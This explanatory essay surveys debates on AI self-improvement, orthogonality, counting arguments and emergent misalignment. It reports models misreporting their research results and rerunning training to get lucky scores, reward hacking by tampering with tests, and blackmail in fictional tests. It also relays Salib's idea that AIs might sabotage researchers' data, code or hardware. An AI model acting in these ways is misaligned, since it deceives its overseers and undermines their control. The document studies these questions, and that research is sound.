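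On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for that, the figure was 15 percent, and Sol seemed to have achieved even this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, though Fable 5 claimed it did. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs so that one would score well by luck. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out altogether. An AI that misreports its results like this would be a poor judge of its own improvements.

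Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but neither model fully matched the original. So the idea was hard to carry out as well as to come up with. But this was a single task, and it compared the models with a published success. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good with the same budget.

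AI systems do better at smaller pieces of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training from fairly vague instructions. It also reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, leaving people only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic added that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models "High" for self-improvement. People requested all of this work, so it doesn't show whether an AI would improve itself if nobody asked.

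### Salib's argument that most AIs would hold back

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turns the usual case for danger from AI against the claim that AIs would improve themselves. When he writes that an AI "fears" or "wants" something, he means only that it acts as if it did. His argument has three premises:

1. A more capable AI would endanger the AI that made it, much as superhuman AI would endanger people.
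2. Most AIs that could improve themselves would see this danger before they knew how to avoid it.
3. These AIs could hold back together, even if each was under pressure to go ahead.

He concludes that self-improvement is fairly unlikely even once it is possible. He assumes the standard case for danger, so his argument is aimed at people who already accept it. Someone who thinks a superhuman AI would probably be harmless to people has no reason to think one would harm the AI that built it.

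A successor might be dangerous to its maker. For example, if an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it, the new AI may take the paperclip AI apart for its metal. Giving the successor the same goal doesn't necessarily help, because the two are competitors if each counts only the paperclips it makes itself.

The paperclip AI could instead retrain itself on the scoring that originally produced it. But suppose that training rewarded it for making paperclips and it came to pursue bending metal. A successor trained on the same scoring might discover that casting paperclips in moulds is quicker, and come to pursue casting. It would make more paperclips, but it would be a disaster by the first AI's standard because it wouldn't pursue bending metal. The first AI couldn't easily copy its own goal into the successor either, because nobody knows how to read a goal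 from an AI's weights.

Salib considers two safer kinds of improvement. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to be the one that bends metal, every copy is a rival. It could also move to faster hardware, but it might need to build a chip factory first, and people would probably notice.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents more than doubled their score on SWE-bench without changing the language model's weights. If a system's goals are mostly in its weights, it could improve its tools in this way with little risk of changing those goals. Some risk remains because new instructions can also change a model's behaviour, and a frozen model limits how far the improvement can go. An AI that accepted Salib's reasoning might still improve itself quite a lot before it had any reason to stop.

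Premise 2 depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the danger in doing so, and to reliably pass on its goals. There are six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects the AI to do |
|---|---|
| Improve, see danger, pass on goals | Improve at first, then pause |
| Improve, pass on goals, see danger | Improve without pausing |
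| See danger, improve, pass on goals | Hold back until it can pass on its goals |
| See danger, pass on goals, improve | Hold back until it can do both |
| Pass on goals, see danger, improve | Improve as soon as it can |
| Pass on goals, improve, see danger | Improve as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the order in the third row is by far the most likely, because easier abilities usually come before harder ones. To see the danger, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be able to do advanced AI research. Passing on its goals is harder still, since most ways of building a more capable AI would produce one with other goals. Similarly, most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can build a better AI, and nobody knows how to make sure it has the right goals. Salib therefore predicts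 that progress will level off for a while when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

But a system can explain a danger without acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain the risk that one AI poses to another. Later models still help build new AI whenever a company asks. Their help is weak evidence against his argument, because a smaller model such as Luna is no threat to Sol, and because he is writing about AIs that pursue goals of their own. He accepts that people might use less self-aware systems to improve AI and calls this a serious danger, but his argument doesn't apply to it.

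Salib credits the economist Joshua Gans with an earlier version of the argument, based on formal economic models. Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it could never solve the problem of controlling them. A 2017 review of AI safety papers called both assumptions highly debatable, but Salib's version does not depend on either.

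### When an AI would go ahead anyway

An AI that knew how to pass on its goals would have little to fear from a successor. Salib adds in a footnote that it might gladly accept being replaced. His main reply is that if passing on goals turned out to be easy, people would probably learn to do it too, and could then give AIs goals that are safe for people.

Some recent evidence suggests that parts of the problem are easier for AI than he supposed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of a model. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Together with Epoch's experiment, this makes it less obvious that improving AI comes before controlling its goals. But Chen and colleagues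 chose failures that existing tests can measure, and an AI trying to pass on a goal that nobody can read from its weights would have no such test.

Salib's argument can apply even to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. If an AI cares how many paperclips exist, whoever makes them, it won't object to being scrapped by a better paperclip maker. The LessWrong Wiki mentions a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself to make way for the stronger one. But the paperclip AI would still object to a successor that made something else.

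How much this matters depends on how likely a successor is to keep the AI's goal. Suppose the AI expects to make 100 paperclips as it is, and a successor would make 1,000 if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of its keeping the goal is above 10 percent, so an AI could see the danger and still go ahead. Salib's better point is that the AI could wait. If the chance is 20 percent today, going ahead now gives an expected 200 paperclips. If some years of research would raise the chance to 90 percent but reduce the output by a tenth, waiting gives an expected 0.9 × 900, or 810, so a patient AI would wait.

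Rivals make waiting riskier. If a competitor might take all the metal in the meantime, we have to multiply the 810 by the chance that it won't. Waiting is still better unless the competitor is more than about 75 percent likely to take the metal first, which might well be the case in a close race between several AIs.

Salib thinks AIs could escape such races more easily than people can. There might be only a few AIs able to improve themselves, and exact copies could predict what the others would do. AIs might also prove their intentions by showing one another their code. This last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because if an AI can't read its own goals from its weights well enough to pass them on, its rivals can't read them well enough to trust it. Exact copies would do better, but AIs from competing companies wouldn't be copies of one another. Salib concedes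 in a footnote that proving intentions through code may be hard.

People could also keep building more capable systems even if existing AIs chose not to improve themselves. Salib suggests that the AIs might stop them by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs could save people from building a superintelligence. But AIs that did this would already be working against their makers without being stopped. If they didn't, companies could go on to build a superintelligence themselves, and Salib accepts that this might happen without any AI choosing to improve itself.

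## Why intelligence alone would not bring concern for people

A superintelligence would understand people better than any psychologist does, including what they fear and how much they want to live. Defenders of premise 2 say that, contrary to what many people expect, this understanding would not make it care about people. They usually appeal to the orthogonality thesis.

### Three versions of the orthogonality thesis

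Bostrom's thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. There are a few odd exceptions, such as a very simple program, which may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference website, also excludes goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

People use the name for at least three different claims:

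- **Possibility.** A highly intelligent agent could exist with almost any goal. This is Bostrom's claim.
- **Equal ease.** Any goal is as easy to build into an intelligent machine as any other.
- **Independence.** Learning how intelligent a real machine is tells you nothing about its goals.

To support the claim that an intelligent agent could have any goal, Arbital's entry describes aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People could readily work out how to make a lot of paperclips, and a machine could do the same planning without being paid if paperclips were its goal. A sceptical commenter on Arbital replied that a huge range of possible minds need not include every combination of intelligence and goal. There are infinitely many whole numbers, for example, but none has two different prime factorisations. Arbital's entry also gives mathematical formulas for agents that would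 pursue any goal. These agents would have to be larger than the world around them, so nobody could build one, and the simplest of them can't modify themselves. But the formulas show that logic doesn't require every intelligent agent to have the same goal.

Bostrom did not think all goals were equally easy to give an AI. He thought it would be easier to build one that calculates the decimals of pi than one with human-like values. The claim that intelligence and goals are independent is much stronger than anything he argued for, but people often take it to be the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible, so the wording may explain some of the confusion.

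Premise 2 depends on the possibility claim, because if every highly intelligent agent had to care about people, an unplanned superintelligence would too. It doesn't require that all goals be equally easy to combine with high intelligence, or that intelligence and goals be independent. If every superintelligence loved symmetrical patterns, intelligence and goals would be closely related, but people would be no safer.

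Premise 2, though, is a claim about likelihood, so possibility alone isn't enough to establish it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more modest conclusion from the thesis. Because a very capable system is not guaranteed to value human welfare or dislike power, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing one that it won't seek power.

### Indifference, hostility, ignorance and error

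The paperclip maximizer, Bostrom's example from 2003, could know what people value and still choose its actions only by how many paperclips they would produce. It could predict what a judge would say about a murder, and use its knowledge of human values to negotiate for steel or to pretend to be nice for a while.

To illustrate indifference, suppose a machine's score is the number of paperclips plus *w* times human welfare, where *w* is the weight it gives to people. It can build a factory on a town's only farmland, which would yield 1,000 paperclips and reduce the town's welfare by 50 units, or in a desert, which would yield 990 paperclips and hurt nobody.

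| Weight on human welfare | Farmland | Desert | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (concern) | 950 | 990 | Desert |
| 0 (indifference) | 1,000 | 990 | Farmland |
| −1 (hostility) | 1,050 | 990 | Farmland |

The indifferent machine and the hostile one both choose the farmland. If the desert site yielded 1,010 paperclips instead, the indifferent machine would build there, because it harms people only when it gains something by doing so. The hostile one would still choose the farmland, giving up paperclips to harm people. A little concern for people may not help much. With a weight of 0.1 and the original yields, the farmland scores 995 and the desert site 990, so the town still loses its farmland.

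A machine that cares about people might also build on the farmland because it doesn't know that anyone lives there or because it miscalculates. More intelligence would tend to fix both problems, since an intelligent machine learns more and makes fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't lead a machine that gives people zero weight to start caring about them. Arbital adds that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't even disagree with people about the value of human life, because it calculates what things are worth only in paperclips.

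Some philosophers would say that a machine with such a goal isn't fully rational. Bostrom responds with Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Bostrom leaves open whether this man is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Defining "intelligence" or "rationality" to exclude paperclip maximizers wouldn't make such a machine any less powerful.

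### The complexity of value

Paperclips are a deliberately absurd goal, but Yudkowsky has long argued that a goal closer to what people want might not be much safer, because human values are complex. People care about health, friendship, freedom, fairness and much else, and no short formula sums all this up. In one of his examples, a machine that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and repeat it for ever.

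A goal that leaves out only a few human values can still lead to a much worse future, because a maximizer will give up any amount of something it doesn't value for a tiny gain in something it does. For example, a machine that valued people's health but not their freedom would lock everyone indoors all winter to prevent a few colds.

Goals picked at random would do much worse. If people valued only twenty things, and a random goal had an independent 50% chance of including each one, only about one goal in a million (1 in 2^20) would include them all. The figure is only an illustration, since real goals don't form this way.

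The complexity of human values suggests that a machine with the wrong goal would leave out much of what people want, but it is weaker evidence that the machine would cause their deaths. Keeping people alive is a much simpler aim than giving them good lives, and a machine could have the first aim without the second. Complexity also matters less if a machine can learn values without anyone writing them down. Language models learn English grammar from examples, even though it is complicated too.

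### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual case for danger from AI to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

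To escape human control, a machine would need *general intelligence*, the all-round kind that people have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and change them. Critics argue that the orthogonality thesis holds only for *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. The game-playing program AlphaGo has plenty of this skill but has no information about the world beyond its board.

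Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved AlphaGo. People who think such an AI would be dangerous expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To think of these things, it has to look beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a young child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and may let the child win.

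In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied that a superintelligence could think about its goals but would rarely change them, because it could only judge a new goal by its present one. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to care about ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep the goal it has.

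Häggström allows that an AI might sometimes change its goal. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximizer switches to preserving ecosystems, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its goal, but for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, so the argument needs only one meaning of "intelligence".

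He also denies that the Go machine is missing an insight when it fails to conclude that killing people is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing people isn't bad in itself, and greater intelligence wouldn't lead the machine to a false conclusion.

This reply works well for a machine with a single fixed goal. People have many conflicting goals, and often only a vague idea of what they are, so reflection can change them. A trained AI might be more like a person, but it would still have to judge its goals by values it already had. Someone who cares a little about animals may give up meat after thinking it over, but a machine that cared about no living thing would have no such concern to build on. Reflection would lead it to care about people only if there were moral truths that could motivate it whatever its goals were. Häggström admits that his own reply assumes there are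 none.

Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligence threatens human survival. They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do a great deal of damage if people design or use it badly.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects the idea that a superintelligence must be moral, but also explains its appeal. Cleverer people tend to be better at reasoning and learning, which should include reasoning about morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The physicist Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. But those scientists had ordinary human sympathies to reason from, so their example is weak evidence about a machine that may have none.

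*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not make a superintelligence good. It would also have to be true that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths, and that anyone who learns them will act on them, which philosophers call *moral internalism*. If internalism is false, a Go machine could agree that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and do it anyway. Häggström calls the combination of all three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility that it is true lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

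Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine might excel at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. Arbital notes that modern philosophers usually use "internalism" for the weaker claim that when I call an act right, I am partly saying that I have some motive to do it. A machine could predict such judgments accurately without making any of its own. Dung likewise thinks that the argument from realism and internalism rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

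Even if the whole Tall Order were true, morality might not favour human survival. Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only good. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn all the matter it could, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the superintelligence uses the other hundred billion galaxies to maximise pleasure.

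Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful that AI and people could come to share moral values, but not while people control AI by force. She thinks an AI wouldn't willingly keep moral rules that people used to suppress it. This view is hard to combine with the strong kind of internalism, because if moral truths motivated everyone who knew them, they would motivate a badly treated machine too. Her worry makes more sense if moral knowledge gives an agent one motive among several.

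*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is never separate from values. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values are independent, but it doesn't make concern for people any more likely. The values serve the organism itself, as a spider's do when it catches a fly.

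### The counting argument

If a superintelligence might not care about people, the next question is how likely that is. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes and then criticises a common answer. According to this answer, a superintelligent AI will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, and people could survive under only a tiny fraction of them. Unless there is good reason to think training strongly favours that fraction, the AI will probably have some other goal.

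Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that training doesn't pick goals at random. They were criticizing an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real goals, but the reasoning is the same. They showed that this reasoning gives the wrong answer about arithmetic. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 example problems. There are 100 million possible problems, so the number of ways to answer the examples correctly and the rest arbitrarily has about 430 million digits. Almost none of these ways gets even half of the other answers right. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but networks trained like this do learn to add.

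A network can fit its training examples and still fail on new cases. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. Those networks were almost perfect on the examples and no better than chance on new cases. Ordinary training avoided such bad solutions, producing a network with quite similar weights that got 98.5 percent of the new cases right.

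They blame the *principle of indifference*, a rule that gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. (It has nothing to do with indifference to people.) Bertrand's paradox, which the May 2026 post explains, shows what can go wrong. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose it:

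- Pick both ends at random on the circle: 1/3.
- Pick a point at random along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles: 1/2.
- Pick the middle of the line at random inside the circle: 1/4.

All three methods treat their possibilities equally. Similarly, the share of goals that include concern for people depends on how you list the goals, and nobody knows which list, if any, matches what training does.

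Steven Byrnes defended counting arguments in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that a proper count includes every setting of a network's weights that produces the same behaviour. Many more settings produce a simple pattern, such as addition, than a complicated one, so counting predicts that networks will learn to add.

Byrnes also argued that correct answers reveal much less about an AI's goals than about whether a network has learned to add. A network that adds correctly in every new case has learned what its makers wanted, but a capable AI with almost any goal could give the right answers during training, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. This reply assumes that the AI can plan and deceive over long periods. Byrnes accepts that the counting argument would be negligible evidence of doom if there were other reasons to rule out such scheming.

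Another comment on the essay describes an experiment that offers some support to each side. An AI was trained to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead, a goal nobody had chosen, because both goals earned the same score in training. When researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new training games, but the AI didn't learn any of them.

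Joe Carlsmith, the AI safety researcher whose report Belrose and Pope criticised, welcomed their essay but said it did not address all his arguments. He pointed to two that consider the path training takes, not just the number of places it could end. Belrose replied to critics that anyone who gives up the principle of indifference must also give up the counting argument, whatever they think an AI's goals are.

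The May 2026 post takes a position between the two sides. One commenter argued that friendly goals will be a tiny share of any list of goals unless someone deliberately weights the list in their favour. The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without great difficulty. Nobody knows how hard it is to design training that produces concern for people as reliably as evolution produces legs. The author accepts counting as some evidence, but thinks it deserves less weight the further it is from how developers train AI. A count of all possible goals leaves out the fact that companies train their systems on human writing and keep adjusting them when they behave badly, so it is a poor guide to how likely those systems are to care about people.

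## Whether concern for people could arise without being designed

Premise 2 is that a general AI would lack concern for people unless someone designed it to have that concern. But nobody designed people's concern for one another. Evolution produced it without any plan, and parents still run into burning houses for their children and people give blood to strangers. Since concern can arise without being designed, defenders of premise 2 need a reason to think it wouldn't arise that way in an AI.

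### How people came to care

Biologists have two main explanations of why natural selection favoured helping others. One is *kin selection*, which works through shared genes. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene (1/2 for a full sibling, 1/8 for a first cousin). If someone gives up one child and a sibling has three more as a result, *rb* is 1.5 and the gene spreads. If the help goes to a cousin instead, the gene doesn't spread, because *rb* is 0.375, which is less than the one child given up.

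Reciprocity, which Robert Trivers analysed in 1971, explains why unrelated people help each other. A hunter who shares meat today may get some back in a bad week. If he gives up one unit of food and a returned favour is worth three, he gains on average as long as the chance of a return is above one in three. For this to work, the two hunters have to meet again, remember who helped and be able to stop helping a cheat.

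Natural selection gave people affection, gratitude and guilt, and they act on these feelings rather than calculating what they gain by helping others. The feelings extend well beyond the conditions that produced them. People love adopted children, and they nurse dying friends who will never return the help. But the feelings also have limits. People have kept slaves, and they kill billions of animals a year for food.

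AI training shares few of these conditions. An AI has no relatives among people, and if anything like kin selection acted on AIs, it would favour concern for copies of the same AI. Reciprocity is a closer match, because answers that people like score highly in training, and people can retrain or switch off a system that behaves badly. This favours behaviour that people approve of while they still have that power. They might be unable to retrain or switch off a superintelligence. It might go on helping them anyway, as someone might nurse a dying friend who can't return the help, or it might have learned to help only when doing so benefits it.

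Training also differs from evolution in that a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who care for one another. If concern for people arises in an AI without being designed, it is more likely to come from imitating that writing than from kinship.

### Goertzel's "mind children"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute. In 2010 he explained why he disagreed with it, in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced general AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from four claims and answered each of them:

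- **A mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly to people.** Goertzel found this plausible but wasn't convinced. Wide intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings.
- **Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.** He doubted this, because human values have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms.
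- **A general AI would probably improve itself so fast that people couldn't stop it.** He thought this possible, but very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress up to that level to be fairly gradual.
- **An AI that improved itself this fast would probably not respect people's right to exist, unless it started from a provably safe design.** He had no strong view, and thought the answer would depend on features of the AI that only experiments could identify.

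Most of this amounts to saying the Scary Idea is unproven, and Goertzel complained that its supporters kept shifting from "possible" to "likely". His answer about fragile values is weaker. Values have varied between centuries, but always in people, who all feel hunger and pain and mostly love their children. We can infer little from that about a machine with none of these feelings. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical general AI safe, and proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids to study their ethics. Researchers have since run many similar experiments, though on language models, which Goertzel does not expect to become general AI.

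Goertzel answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He accepts that a random mind would probably not care about people, but argues that nobody will pick one at random. He says people will make "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

This is a good reply to anyone who counts all possible goals, but it doesn't contradict premise 2, because people who start an AI off with human values are designing it to care about people. Goertzel's reply suggests instead that premise 2 could be true and the danger still small, since makers would normally build in that concern. Serving "at least some" humans is also a weak requirement, because a system could serve one company's customers, or one army, without caring about anybody else.

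Goertzel's other argument is about concern that arises without being designed. He says that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also show more compassion, and that humans, the most intelligent mammals, have the widest compassion. He accepts that a brilliant mind could in theory have stupid values, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of values.

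Kin selection is another possible explanation for why intelligence and care for others tend to go together in animals. Mammals feed their young on milk, so a mother who didn't care for her offspring would have no surviving young. Animals with a different family life don't fit the pattern so well. Octopuses are clever but mostly solitary. Worker ants have tiny brains and spend their lives feeding their sisters. Intelligence may still let an animal extend its sympathy to more kinds of creature.

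### Knowing what people want

An AI that learns from human writing will at least learn what people usually mean. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this makes a disaster much less likely for *language agents*, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of running in a local election. It spent the day canvassing, and by evening the whole town was discussing its chances.

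Engineers had to give older systems their goals as formulas, which often went wrong. In one experiment, they wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. The owner of a language agent could simply tell it to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and its language model would distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys it didn't need when there were more keys than chests. A language model can infer that the spare keys are useless.

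Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used Carlsmith's estimates to show how much this might matter. He had put the chance that general AI, once built, would lead to catastrophe through loss of control at about 10 percent. He got this by multiplying four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems seek power, that they succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this is a catastrophe. Language agents lower the first three:

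- Carlsmith's figures: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = about 10 percent
- With modest reductions: 0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 = about 1.9 percent
- With large reductions: 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 = about 0.05 percent

The modest reductions make catastrophe about five times less likely, and the large ones make it about 200 times less likely, so the result depends mainly on how much someone already thinks plain-language goals help.

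Like the paperclip maximizer, though, an AI can understand what people want without being motivated by it. A language agent might refrain from hurting people because its list of goals includes "Do not harm humans", but somebody has to write that goal, and the agent would apply the same understanding to a crueller one. The philosopher Yum objected that such agents would also serve malicious users. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI.

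Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a case that tests undesigned concern more directly. A language agent is running a submarine that mines the seabed, out of contact with its owners, when it meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining is harming. Nobody has told the agent to care about such creatures. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit a real danger that it would carry on mining, but say that people might well do the same. That seems fair, but it also means that understanding human aims, even combined with human-like reasoning, doesn't guarantee concern for anyone the instructions don't mention.

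They also considered whether the language model inside an agent might have goals of its own and secretly include them in the agent's plans. They thought this would be very difficult, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and any long-term plot would have to be stored in files that people can read. Both points are weaker now, because companies train current models specifically to work as agents, and models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

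### Bad conduct that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the training set consisted of 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The answers didn't warn the user about the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

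Other kinds of bad training data can have effects similar to those of flawed code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also describes training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set of advice produced broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers given by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7 percent.

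The effect varies a lot. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but it cites earlier work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training to partly predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. This suggests that the training partly brings out tendencies the model already has.

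These experiments are better evidence about trained concern than about concern that arises by default, because GPT-4o had already been through its maker's safety training and a few thousand bad examples undid much of it. The results also fit the argument from indifference badly, since an indifferent machine would have no reason to praise Nazis. The retrained models behaved more like villains than like paperclip maximizers, probably because they had learned about villains from human writing, and a model that imitates human writing can pick up cruelty as well as kindness.

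The Llama experiment also distinguishes knowing from caring. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to honesty in the original model, and shifted the misaligned model's activity towards that pattern while it was running. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2 percent to between 74.6 and 79.4 percent, depending on the method, above the original model's 56.3 percent. The misaligned model evidently still had something that worked as a representation of honesty, but had been acting on it less. The intervention reduced misaligned answers only to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent, so honesty was just part of what had gone wrong.

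### Concern that depends on the setting

Developers can try to repair such a model by training it on good examples, but Dubiński and colleagues found that this may only hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip.

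They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Asking the model to format its answers as code raised the figure to 25 percent. Some misalignment of this kind remained when they trained a model first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations.

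Standard tests can miss other damage too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 models, made by retraining eight models on each of 13 datasets. Models retrained on one set of incorrect mathematics scored zero on the usual eight questions, even though their measured deception had shifted by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples deliberately. A November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic comes closer to an unplanned goal, because its misalignment arose from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by means its makers didn't intend. For instance, a model might tamper with the tests in a coding task instead of fixing the program. Training then strengthens the cheating, and in this study the bad behaviour spread beyond it. Dubiński and colleagues note that the model was still misaligned in some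 contexts after further training on human feedback.

One remedy, known as *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed on the task. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is less likely to start cheating in general. Anthropic has used it in training its own models. In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that it prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that sentences resembling the permission could still trigger it, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was usually smaller, but didn't disappear, when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, as it probably does in Anthropic's training.

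Reward hacking matters for premise 2 because an imperfect score is enough to cause it, even if nobody wants a bad model or makes an unusual mistake. The study shows that ordinary training for ability can work against whatever concern a model has, but it doesn't show that a model without any safety training would be indifferent to people.

### Stories about AI

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. They considered three causes: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from other training, or the safety training had left gaps. They now mostly blame the gaps. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation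 like this, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. It probably learned those expectations from science fiction.

They tested this by changing the name of the AI in one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character. They also trained a model on new stories in which AIs behave well. The model then misbehaved less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. Training on a larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

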